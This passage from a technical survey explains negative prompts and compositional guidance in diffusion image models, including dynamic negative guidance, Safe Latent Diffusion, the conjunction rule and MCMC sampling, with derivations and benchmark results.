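At $\alpha = 0.9$, only about one sample in five million lies above −2, compared with almost 98% of the wanted outputs. At $\alpha = 1$, the formula becomes $e^{-2x}$, which grows without limit as $x$ decreases, so no constant can make the total probability one.

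The standard rule for negative prompts has a milder form of the same weakness. Its exponents, $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, add to one, so with these two Gaussians the result is $N(-2(\gamma-1), 1)$. This is always a proper distribution, but at $\gamma = 7.5$ its centre is at −13. If the unwanted distribution is narrower than the wanted one, with a variance below about 0.87, the rule defines no distribution at this $\gamma$, although a sampler still returns an image because it takes a finite number of steps.

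Koulischer and colleagues describe the same flaw in terms of how guidance pushes a sample at each step. Reversing the sign of the guidance reverses the push, but it is still strongest on the samples that least resemble the condition, and those samples need no push when the aim is to avoid the condition.

Suppose the user wants to exclude +1 in the earlier two-value data with 10% noise. The reversed push is about 19 at a noisy value of −0.5, where the clean value is almost certainly −1 already, but only about 0.001 at 0.5, where the clean value is almost certainly +1.

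Negative prompts often work in practice despite this. Koulischer and colleagues caution that failures in one or two dimensions do not necessarily carry over to images, whose distribution is far more complicated than a few separate clusters.

### Making the push depend on need

Dynamic negative guidance, the method that Koulischer and colleagues propose, starts from a target that does express "not":

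$$p(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x)\bigr).$$

By Bayes' rule, this expression is proportional to the distribution of examples that do not meet the condition. The expression never exceeds $p(x)$, so its total is finite. It defines negation as an operation on distributions, alongside the products and mixtures that combine several conditions.

To get a guidance rule, write $p$ for $p_t(c \mid x)$ and take the gradient of the logarithm of the new factor:

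$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p.$$

The gradient of $\log p$ is the familiar difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. The guided score is therefore

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) - \lambda\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[\nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x)\bigr],$$

where $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to the target above. The only change from reversed guidance is the factor $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the sample has the unwanted content. The factor is about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 9 at $p = 0.9$.

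In the two-value example, the odds are about 13,000 to 1 at 0.5 and 1 to 13,000 at −0.5. Multiplying each push by the odds at that point swaps the two values, so the push becomes 19 at 0.5, where it is needed, and 0.001 at −0.5, where it isn't.

With exact scores and probabilities, $\lambda = 1$ also avoids the mismatch that affects tilted distributions. Applying Bayes' rule at each noise level gives exactly the noisy version of the permitted examples, so removing the condition before adding noise gives the same result as removing it afterwards. This does not generally hold at other strengths. Koulischer and colleagues checked the exact case with one-dimensional clusters. Guiding away from one cluster gave the same distribution as guiding toward the rest, while reversed guidance missed the target completely.

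### Estimating the probability

A diffusion model does not supply $p_t(c \mid x)$, so the sampler has to keep a running estimate. It begins with a guess, such as 1%, and updates it after every step. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean that DDPM predicts for the next noisy image with the unwanted condition, $\mu$ the mean it predicts without that condition, and $s_t^2$ the variance of the fresh noise. Then

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} - \frac{1}{2s_t^2}\Bigl(\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_c\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

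The estimate rises if the new image is closer to $\mu_c$ than to $\mu$. Guidance already requires both predictions, so the update adds little computation.

The estimate falls more easily than it rises, because a model trained only on cats can be badly wrong about a half-formed image of a truck, while a general model is rarely far wrong about a cat. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues shrink each update to roughly a fifth of its size, usually add a small upward offset, and keep the estimate within fixed limits.

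The limits matter because the odds are very sensitive near $p = 1$, as *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out. Raising the estimate from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the factor from 9 to 99.

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, add that the error in the running estimate has no known bound. Their alternative generates many samples together, uses them to train a classifier for the unwanted condition during generation, and reweights the samples. As the number of samples grows, their distribution approaches $p(x)(1 - p(c \mid x))^\lambda$, so more computation improves accuracy.

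### Removing a class and removing an object

Removing one class from a model that generates ten is a clear test, because the correct result is equal shares of the other nine. Koulischer and colleagues removed each of the digits 0 to 3 from a model of MNIST, and each of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats from a model of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used a classifier to count the forbidden images that remained, and the KL divergence to measure how far the class shares were from the ideal. They computed FID from 10,240 images at each setting.

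At guidance strengths that nearly eliminated the forbidden class, dynamic guidance had better FID and more even class shares than reversed guidance for all eight classes. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that varies the guidance in a different way. The class shares were still not exactly right, with too many ones and sevens after zeros were removed, and too few twos and fives, which look more like zeros. Safe Latent Diffusion could achieve better FID in a less strict setting, where about 3% of images still showed aeroplanes, compared with 10% before removal.

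The test on Stable Diffusion 2 used five prompts that imply an object without naming it. For example, a prompt for a classic British breakfast usually produces an egg. Each prompt had a related negative prompt, such as "egg, sausage" for the breakfast, and an unrelated one, "the view of a skyline". A good method should change the picture only when the negative prompt is related.

Koulischer and colleagues measured the change with CLIP, a network that represents images as lists of numbers whose similarity one can compare. Their score is the similarity to the unguided image under the unrelated negative prompt, minus the similarity under the related one. Over 32 images per setting, dynamic guidance averaged 0.052 and ordinary negative prompts 0.007. (The five values listed for ordinary negative prompts average 0.012, which does not change the ranking.)

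This supports the claim that dynamic guidance switches off automatically when there is nothing to remove. It is weaker evidence of successful removal, because Koulischer and colleagues did not use a detector to check whether the egg was gone. They also tuned the settings separately for each of the five prompts.

### When negation takes effect

The odds factor changes during generation, so a negative prompt may be more useful at some steps than at others. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this timing in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. The model's cross-attention layers link each word to regions of the image. For 10 pairs of prompts and 10 random seeds, the researchers compared the strength of the negative word's links with that of the most closely related word in the prompt. For example, they compared the negative word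 "glasses" with "woman".

The relative strength peaked at about step 5 for nouns and levelled off at about step 10 for adjectives such as "ugly". Ban and colleagues attribute the delay to the sampler running the network separately for the prompt and the negative prompt, on the same noisy image. The run for "glasses" can't place them until the run for the prompt has produced a face. From then on, both predictions contain glasses in the same place, and subtracting one from the other cancels them. In a failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative word did not reach the right region until step 8, when the plant was almost complete.

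Applying a negative prompt too early can add the thing it was meant to keep out, an effect Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. In one example, the picture generated without a negative prompt had no glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps added them.

The proposed explanation is that subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from a plain sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding one would, and the model's next prediction begins to turn this mark into a tower. While the negative prompt stays active, it cancels the developing tower. If the negative prompt stops after a few steps, later predictions continue to develop the tower, and it appears in the image.

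The evidence for the first part is reasonable. Across five prompt pairs, the positive prediction contained more of the unwanted object's direction when the negative prompt was active. The second part relies on the finding that successive noise predictions point in very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%. This is weak support, because two almost identical noisy images should give almost identical predictions anyway. Attention is also an indirect measure, since a strong link between a word and a region doesn't prove that the word changed the region.

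Directly changing the timing gives better evidence. In one example, negation that began at step 1 took about 10 steps to remove an object, while negation that began at step 6 took about 4. After step 11, negation no longer removed the object.

Ban and colleagues then applied negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15, using 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets. They used GPT-4V, a model that can describe images, to check whether the object was gone. By this measure, the shorter window removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when negative prompts were applied at every step. (The table's caption swaps these two figures, but the paper's ratio of 85% fits only this reading.) But in 83% of comparisons, the picture from the shorter window was closer to the original.

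A fixed window is only a rough guide. Koulischer and colleagues found that their dynamic factor peaked at different steps for different prompts, and even for different images from the same prompt. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) also varies the negative prompt itself. At a few steps, a vision-language model inspects the estimated clean image and writes a new negative prompt for any unsafe content it finds.

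Models that generate in one or a few steps leave little or no time to wait. Nguyen and colleagues tested three of them with a small set of prompts, such as "a photo of a person" with the negative prompt "male". With the standard rule, the unwanted feature was absent from 14–30% of images made in four steps and from none made in one step. Without a negative prompt, it was absent from 23–44%. In one-step generation, the rule blended two pictures and left visible artefacts.

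Their own method subtracts the negative prompt's contribution inside the network's attention layers, similar to subtracting a steering vector in a language model. It succeeded in 97–100% of images and increased computation by about 2%. But because it changes activations, there is no formula for the distribution it should produce. On longer-running models, *Negation without Confusion* (2026) finds that existing suppression methods follow negations better than the base model but often reduce image quality.

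### What remains when the predictions agree

The choice of anchor matters most when the prompt and the negative prompt lead to the same prediction, $\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) = \hat\epsilon(x_t, n)$, because the guidance difference is then zero in both versions of the rule and each returns only its anchor. The standard rule returns $\hat\epsilon(x_t, n)$, the prediction for the content the user wanted to exclude. The version with an unconditional anchor returns $\hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$, which depends on neither text.

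Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* and show that it sets in gradually. If the two predictions are a distance $\delta$ apart, the guided prediction is $\gamma\delta$ from its anchor under either rule. As $\delta$ shrinks, the guided prediction drifts toward the unwanted content under the standard rule and toward an ordinary image under the alternative. Raising $\gamma$ delays the drift but can't prevent it, because $\gamma\delta$ is still zero when $\delta$ reaches zero.

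Jain and colleagues therefore use the unconditional anchor as a safe default for blocking harmful content. They also add a step for when the two predictions are already close, which adjusts the noisy image to bring them closer still, so that the sampler falls back on the neutral prediction. On a difficult set of test prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found nudity in 34.7% of images with the standard rule and 2.1% with the full method. The full method's FID on ordinary COCO prompts was 17.4, compared with 18.3 for the standard rule and 16.7 with no suppression. The extra step may account for part of the improvement in safety, so these figures don't measure the effect of the anchor alone.

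Reversing the sign still doesn't implement "not" correctly when the anchor is the unconditional prediction. When the predictions differ, the push lacks the odds factor and can carry samples too far. The unconditional prediction is also only as safe as the model's ordinary output, which can contain unwanted content.

### An early method with a gate

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, was an early attempt to apply negative guidance only where an image needs it. It uses a fixed description $n$ of unsafe content, including violence and nudity, and the rule

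$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + \gamma\,\Bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t,c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) - m\,\bigl(\hat\epsilon(x_t,n) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The gate $m$ has a separate value for each element of the noisy image. The rule is ordinary guidance toward the prompt where $m = 0$, and the negative-prompt rule with an unconditional anchor where $m = 1$.

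To set the gate, the sampler subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompt's prediction, element by element. If the difference is above a threshold, the gate is closed. Otherwise, its value is the size of the difference times a large constant, up to a maximum of 1. (The printed formula has "max" where the limit described in the text requires "min".) The comparison is a rough substitute for the probability that the image is unsafe, but it lets the sampler change one part of the image and leave the rest alone. *VSF* (2025) notes that dynamic negative guidance cannot do this, because its factor changes from step to step but not from region to region.

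In three of the four recommended settings, the method also waits 7 to 15 steps before acting, so that the image's composition can form first. A momentum term strengthens the push on elements that the method keeps moving in the same direction.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts from real users that were likely to produce inappropriate images. They generated ten images per prompt and measured FID separately on COCO.

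| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

An ordinary negative prompt with the same description left 18% of images inappropriate, about the same as the medium setting. The classifiers were strict, and Schramowski and colleagues believe most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. The maximum setting acts from the first step with a very high threshold, so it loses much of the selectivity the gate was meant to provide.

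The paper concluded that making images safer did not reduce their quality, despite the rise in FID, because 62–64% of users' judgements rated the safer image as equal or better. Because that figure includes ties, it does not show that people preferred the safer images, and the other 36–38% of judgements rated the safer image as worse.

Jain and colleagues later measured a larger loss of image quality. FID was 16.7 with no suppression, 21.2 at the medium setting and 28.8 at the maximum, compared with 18.3 for an ordinary negative prompt. On the 2022 collection of users' prompts, the ordinary negative prompt also left nudity in fewer images than the maximum setting did, 0.74% compared with 1.74%. Jain and colleagues looked only for nudity and used a shorter, more specific negative prompt, which may explain why their ranking differs from the original one.

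## Combining several conditions

A request often has several parts, such as a dog, a red hat and the style of an oil painting. A user can put them all in one prompt, or the model can make a separate prediction for each part and combine the predictions at every step. The second method can produce combinations that are not in the training data.

The idea is older than diffusion models. In 2002, Geoffrey Hinton described products of experts, which multiply several simple probability models so that each can specialise in one feature of the data. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, used the same principle to generate images. They trained separate networks to output an energy for each concept, such as "smiling" or "black hair", added the energies, and ran Langevin dynamics to find images with a low total energy. Because energy-based models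 are unstable to train and hard to scale, *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to diffusion models.

### Products, mixtures and negation

Du and colleagues (2023) set out three basic ways to combine distributions, which correspond loosely to AND, OR and NOT.

| Operation | Combined distribution | Outputs it favours |
|---|---|---|
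| Product | $\propto p_1(x)\,p_2(x)$ | Probable under both |
| Mixture | $\tfrac12 p_1(x) + \tfrac12 p_2(x)$ | Probable under either |
| Negation | $\propto p_1(x)/p_2(x)^\alpha$ | Probable under the first but not the second |

Scores are enough for products and negation, since the unknown constants drop out. A product adds the two scores, and negation subtracts $\alpha$ times the second from the first. (Dividing by a distribution is still a poor version of "not", for the reasons that make negative prompts unreliable.)

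A mixture adds the densities before taking the logarithm, and its score is

$$\nabla \log\bigl(p_1 + p_2\bigr) = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\,\nabla\log p_1 + \frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}\,\nabla\log p_2.$$

The weights depend on how probable $x$ is under each distribution, which a standard diffusion network doesn't output. Equal weights give the wrong answer. For $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the average of the two scores is $-x$, which is the score of $N(0,1)$, so samples would gather at 0, where the true mixture has almost no probability.

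Someone who only wants a mixture can avoid the problem by choosing one of the models at random for each image. This fails when the mixture is part of a larger request, such as "red or blue, and on the left", because the correct odds of choosing each model then depend on the unknown constants.

Even a network that outputs energies leaves those constants unknown. Du, Li and Mordatch assumed they were equal, and their estimates suggested this was roughly true. When they asked for an object at one of two positions, 43% of the images had it at the first and 41% at the second. When they multiplied a model of an object's position by a model of its colour, 80% of images had the right position and 81% had the right colour, compared with 98% and nearly 100% when each model was used alone. Negating a colour reduced its frequency from 20% to 10%.

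### The conjunction rule

Liu and colleagues' rule for AND starts from Bayes' rule. For conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x)\,p(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid x).$$

The next step assumes that the conditions are independent given the output. Once the image is known, learning that it meets one condition must say nothing more about whether it meets another. The last factor then splits into separate factors $p(c_i \mid x)$, each of which is an implicit classifier proportional to $p(x \mid c_i)/p(x)$. Hence

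$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and gradients, and giving each condition a weight $w_i$, leads to the conjunction rule:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c_i) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

With one condition, this is classifier-free guidance at $\gamma = w_1$. With $n$ conditions, it takes $n+1$ predictions per step.

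Du, Li and Mordatch multiplied the conditional distributions without dividing by $p(x)$. A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose that unconditioned outputs follow $N(0, I)$, that the first condition affects only the first coordinate, and that the second affects only the second.

| Distribution | Mean | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| Base, $p(x)$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| First condition | (2, 0) | (0.25, 1) |
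| Second condition | (0, 2) | (1, 0.25) |
| Conjunction rule, all weights 1 | (2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Plain product | (1.6, 1.6) | (0.2, 0.2) |

Multiplying Gaussian densities adds their precisions, and dividing by one subtracts its precision. In the first coordinate, the conjunction rule gives a precision of $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$ and a mean of $(4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 - 1 \times 0)/4 = 2$. The plain product has a precision of 5 and a mean of $8/5 = 1.6$.

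The second condition contains no information about the first coordinate, so its distribution there is the base, centred on 0. The plain product counts this as evidence for 0 and pulls the first coordinate's mean away from what the first condition requires. Each further condition adds another copy of the base. With $n$ conditions, each acting on its own coordinate, the plain product puts the mean at $8/(n+3)$, which is 1 for five conditions and 0.67 for nine, while the conjunction rule keeps the mean at 2.

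### When the conditions are not independent

The independence assumption is often harmless for clean images. A finished picture usually shows both whether it contains a dog and whether it contains a hat, so given the picture, neither fact adds information about the other.

But the sampler applies the rule to noisy images, which do not yet determine whether either condition holds. An image of almost pure noise contains almost no information about either condition, so at that stage the two are independent only if they are independent in the training data. Entering the same condition twice, each time with a weight of 1, is the extreme case. The two differences are then identical, and adding them gives ordinary guidance at $\gamma = 2$.

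Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, used coloured handwritten digits to measure the effect of dependence. They trained diffusion models on three versions of the data and asked for particular pairs of digit and colour. In one test they gave the model both conditions at once, and in the other they used the conjunction rule. They checked the results with a classifier.

| Pairs in the training data | Both conditions given together | Conjunction rule |
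|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% |

If most fours in the data are green, a model learns to expect green when asked for a four, which makes a pink four harder to produce. Gaudi and colleagues attribute the failures to learned dependencies and propose a training penalty to reduce them. Some loss could occur even with exact scores, since correlated conditions violate the independence assumption at high noise.

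The bottom row also shows that combining predictions doesn't automatically produce new combinations. Here the rule did much worse than giving the model an unfamiliar pair directly.

### Placing objects, relating them and drawing faces

Liu and colleagues tested their method, composable diffusion, on three image datasets. For each, they trained on single conditions, combined up to three at run time, and generated 5,000 images per setting. A classifier counted an image as correct only if it met every condition.

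The first collection, CLEVR, had 30,000 training images of computer-drawn scenes, each with one to five simple solids such as cubes and spheres. Each image's label gave the position of only one object. The second, Relational CLEVR, had 50,000 similar scenes, each labelled with one relation such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". The third had about 51,000 photographs of faces, with labels for smiling, glasses and gender.

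The table compares composable diffusion with LACE, GLIDE and the energy-based approach. LACE uses classifiers to steer StyleGAN2, an older kind of image generator. GLIDE is a text-conditioned diffusion model, which Liu and colleagues retrained for each task.

| Images and method | One condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object positions** | | | |
| Composable diffusion | 86.4% | 59.2% | 31.4% |
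| Energy-based model | 70.5% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| LACE | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLIDE | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **Object relations** | | | |
| Composable diffusion | 60.4% | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| Energy-based model | 78.1% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| LACE | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GLIDE | 46.2% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| **Faces** | | | |
| Composable diffusion | 99.3% | 92.7% | 68.9% |
| Energy-based model | 98.7% | 93.1% | 30.0% |
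| LACE | 97.6% | 95.7% | 80.9% |
| GLIDE | 98.7% | 48.7% | 27.2% |

The main result is a 24.02-point lead over the energy-based model for three placed objects, but more than two thirds of the images still failed. If each object had appeared independently at the single-object rate, all three would have been in place about 65% of the time, so combining the conditions caused additional errors. FID did not reflect these errors and improved from 29.3 with one condition to 10.5 with three.

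The energy-based model was more accurate on relations at every number of conditions, though its images were less realistic, with FIDs of 44 to 59 compared with 26 to 30. Relations are harder to combine than positions because they often share objects. In one of the paper's examples, a brown sphere has to be below a green sphere and behind a grey cube, so both conditions constrain the position of the same sphere.

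On faces, LACE did better with three attributes, but its FID was about twice as high. The face tests also included negation, in requests such as "glasses and not male".

Liu and colleagues also combined text prompts in the released version of GLIDE, without further training. In their examples, separate prompts for a pink sky, a sailboat and overwater bungalows produced all three, while one long sentence left out the bungalows. They give no success rate for these pictures. In one failure, the prompt "a bear in a red forest" gave a red bear. Combining "a dog" with "the sky" produced a cloud in the shape of a dog, while the single prompt "a dog and the sky" put a dog under the sky. The cloud is consistent with the formula, which favours a picture that is probable under both prompts and doesn't require two separate things.

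### What current models do without help

Text-to-image models have since improved greatly. GenEval is a benchmark of short prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. The model described in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) scores 0.85 on the position prompts, compared with 0.34 for the earlier Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

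Current image models still fail more often when a prompt contains more requirements. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, asked models for CLEVR-style scenes that met one, three or six logical constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". Gemini-3-Pro-Image met all the constraints in 85% of cases when there was one, 48% when there were three and 20% when there were six. The corresponding figures for GPT-Image-2 were 58%, 20% and 0%.

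Every prompt also specified the total number of objects, and counting was a large part of GPT-Image-2's difficulty. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total, its success rate on single constraints rose to 83%. They tested only 25 prompts each for three and six constraints. They also used low-cost settings, and better ones might raise the figures. Many of the constraints are harder than placing an object at a given point, so the results can't be compared directly with those from 2022.

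On the 801 deliberately difficult prompts in GenOlympiad, the best image model, Nano Banana Pro, fully met 23.9% of those that the grader could score. Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. This raised the overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%, but the score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Some failures therefore seem to occur because the model doesn't work out what the picture should contain. A clearer description can fix those, but arranging the contents correctly is a separate problem. Neither benchmark tested the conjunction rule, so it is unclear how much the rule would help a current model.

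### Conditions that act on separate features

The Bayes derivation can't explain every success of the conjunction rule. Suppose every training image contains exactly one object. An image with two objects then has zero probability under each condition, and the formula gives it zero probability too. Yet researchers have combined single-object models to produce scenes with several objects.

In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) define successful composition without requiring any training image to satisfy all the conditions at once. They first specify which features each condition should control, such as the pixels around one location or the style of the whole picture. A combined distribution is a projective composition if each set of features has the same distribution as it would under its own condition alone. For a dog painted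 in oils, the subject should look like a sample from the dog model and the style like a sample from the oil-painting model.

Their condition for success is that the conditions act on separate features. Divide the coordinates of $x$ into non-overlapping sets, with $M_i$ for the ones that condition $i$ controls and $M_b$ for the rest. The base distribution $p_b$ must treat these sets as independent, and each conditional distribution must have the form

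$$p_i(x) = p_i(x_{M_i})\,p_b(x_{\text{all other coordinates}}).$$

Each condition thus replaces its own part of a base sample and leaves everything else as it was. The conjunction rule, with all weights equal to 1, then gives

$$p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_i(x_{M_i}),$$

which is a projective composition.

Under this condition, an ordinary diffusion sampler also produces the right distribution. Noise acts on each coordinate separately, so the unwanted copies of the base cancel at every noise level. In the two-dimensional case above, with noise of variance $t$ added, the second condition and the base both have variance $1+t$ in the first coordinate, and dividing one by the other leaves only the first condition.

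The result extends to more abstract features, such as style and subject, which don't occupy separate pixels. If some smooth, reversible transformation of the image would separate the features, the formula still defines the right combination, even if nobody knows what the transformation is. The guarantee about sampling still holds if the transformation is a rotation of the coordinates, but in general an ordinary sampler may not sample from the distribution that the formula defines.

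### The choice of base

Distributions other than the unconditional one can serve as the base, and Bradley and colleagues show that the choice can determine whether a combination works. They trained models on CLEVR scenes with one object at a known location and tried to combine up to nine objects. With empty scenes as the base, the method placed several objects correctly before quality declined, partly because objects cast shadows on one another or overlapped. When the base was the unconditional distribution, in which each scene has one object at a random location, the method failed completely and often produced no objects.

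A rough calculation explains the empty pictures. Suppose a little noise gives every image some probability, and each missing or extra object lowers an image's log-probability by $D$. For a request for three objects, the rule adds three conditional log-probabilities and subtracts the base log-probability twice.

| Picture | Unconditional base (one object) | Empty base |
|---|---|---|
| All three objects | $3(-2D) - 2(-2D) = -2D$ | $3(-2D) - 2(-3D) = 0$ |
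| No objects | $3(-D) - 2(-D) = -D$ | $3(-D) - 2(0) = -3D$ |

With the unconditional base, the empty scene is more probable than the requested one. With the empty base, the requested scene is more probable.

Liu and colleagues succeeded with an unconditional base because their training scenes were cluttered. If an image has one object at the labelled position and several others at random positions, the rest of the image looks much like an ordinary unconditional image, which is roughly what the theory requires. Bradley and colleagues repeated this set-up with one to five objects per training image and could generate images with more than five, although these had visible defects.

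They also tested the theory on colours. Yellow objects in CLEVR differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. The theory predicts that an ordinary sampler can combine yellow with colours that leave that channel close to its background value. Yellow combined with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with red, green, brown or grey. More elaborate samplers failed on the same colours.

There is less evidence for text prompts. In Stable Diffusion XL, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse", which also specifies the subject. This fits the theory, but the evidence for each case is a single displayed image.

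### Separate features inside one model

The same principle may explain when a single model can handle more conditions than it saw in training. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and then requested scenes with more. The models' designs differed only in how they received the object locations.

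A model that received a grid marking every object could place up to seven objects. A model that received the same locations as a list could place up to three, and one whose grid marked a single random object could place up to two. These limits are generous, because a model only had to succeed some of the time at each number.

In the successful model, each pixel's prediction depended mainly on nearby pixels and location markers, while in the other two, distant markers also affected it. Bradley then changed the architecture of the failing models so that each prediction could use only local information. With the same training data, both could now place nine objects. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because Bradley changed the supposed cause directly.

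Large text-to-image models separate conditions less cleanly. Bradley found that in Stable Diffusion XL, the prediction for a pixel usually depended on many parts of the prompt at once. The network's internal features showed more separation, which is where the theory predicts it for conditions such as style.

### Combined constraints in action plans

The conjunction rule can also combine requirements on a robot's behaviour. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates a sequence of future states, such as the positions of a robot's joints. A second network predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next. The robot takes that action, observes the result and plans again.

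In a simple example, some training paths end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller circle with the same centre. Combining the two conditions gives paths that end in the ring between the circles.

The main test used a simulated robot arm and four blocks. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with one constraint of the form "block A is higher than block B". At run time, they combined constraints to require a particular order for three blocks. The training data included no demonstrations of this combined task.

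| Task | One constraint | Several constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Rearrangement | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| Average | 60.4% | 63.8% |

The standard errors are about three percentage points, so combining constraints did not measurably reduce performance, whereas performance fell steeply in the CLEVR tests. One possible reason is that many failures come from handling the blocks, which is equally difficult with one constraint or several. The constraints are also compatible by design. Ajay and colleagues found that conditions did not have to be strictly independent as long as some plan could satisfy them all.

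Another experiment combined two gaits, bounding and pacing, in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot switched between them, although the product formula is meant to produce movement typical of both at once. Over 1,000 generated sequences, a classifier assigned about 60% of the time to one gait and 38% to the other, but the paper's table and text disagree about which was which. This resembles a mixture spread over time more than a conjunction. But the classifier could only choose among known gaits, so it would not have recognised a true blend.

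## Sampling a combination accurately

Many failures of composition come from the sampler and shrink or disappear when a more accurate sampler uses the same trained networks. Du and colleagues concluded this in 2023, and later researchers have proposed several other corrections that need very different amounts of computation.

Ordinary samplers get even simple products wrong because they combine the distributions after adding noise. The product of two copies of $N(0,1)$ should have variance 0.5. In the limit of small steps, DDPM with the sum of the two scores gives a variance of 1/3, and DDIM shrinks the samples almost to zero.

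The summed score is still useful because, at each noise level, it is exactly the score of the product of the two noisy densities. These products form a sequence that starts with a simple Gaussian and ends, at zero noise, with the correct product. A sampler that followed this sequence would finish with the right distribution. It could do this by letting each sample settle at every noise level, or by running many samples together and adjusting their weights.

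### Letting each sample settle

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution by making many small random moves. With suitable moves, a sample eventually follows the distribution wherever it started. Annealed MCMC applies this to one noise level after another:

1. Start from Gaussian noise.
2. Take several random steps with the combined score for the current noise level.
3. Use the result as the starting point for the next lower noise level.
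4. Repeat until no noise remains.

The simplest move is a Langevin step of size $\eta$, with fresh Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x' = x + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla \log p_t(x) + \sqrt{\eta}\,z.$$

Existing diffusion code needs little change, because a DDPM step that doesn't lower the noise level is already close to a Langevin step. Du and colleagues show that multiplying the DDPM step's random noise by $\sqrt2$ makes the two match. They also had to stop clipping half-finished images to the valid pixel range, because the clipping produced pictures of uniform texture.

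Langevin steps are exact only in the limit of tiny steps. For $N(0,0.5)$, steps of size 0.2 settle at a variance of 0.56. The Metropolis test removes this error by treating each step as a proposal and accepting it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')\,k(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,k(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $k(x' \mid x)$ is the density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. After a rejection, the sample stays where it was.

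The test depends on the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$. The unknown constant cancels, so the ratio can be computed from the difference in energy between the two points. A standard diffusion network gives only the energy's gradient. Du and colleagues therefore trained energy-parameterised models, in which the network defines an energy and the energy's gradient serves as the noise prediction. They used the squared length of an ordinary network's output as the energy. This can't fall below zero, so a sample can't keep moving toward lower energy indefinitely.

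Computing the gradient takes an extra backward pass through the network, which doubles the compute and memory. But the energy also makes mixtures possible, though Du and colleagues had to assume that the models' unknown constants were equal. Their strongest sampler was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives each sample momentum so that it can travel farther between Metropolis tests.

One toy test multiplied a ring of eight Gaussians by a narrow vertical strip and measured the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product. Ordinary sampling scored −6.5, Langevin steps 1.8, and HMC with the Metropolis test 2.7. Ordinary sampling with enough extra steps to match the computation used by MCMC reached only −2.9.

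They also used the conjunction rule to place several cubes in CLEVR scenes. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found every cube in its requested place.

| Cubes requested | Ordinary sampling | Langevin steps | HMC with Metropolis test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 71.8% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 64.1% | 67.9% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 72.7% |

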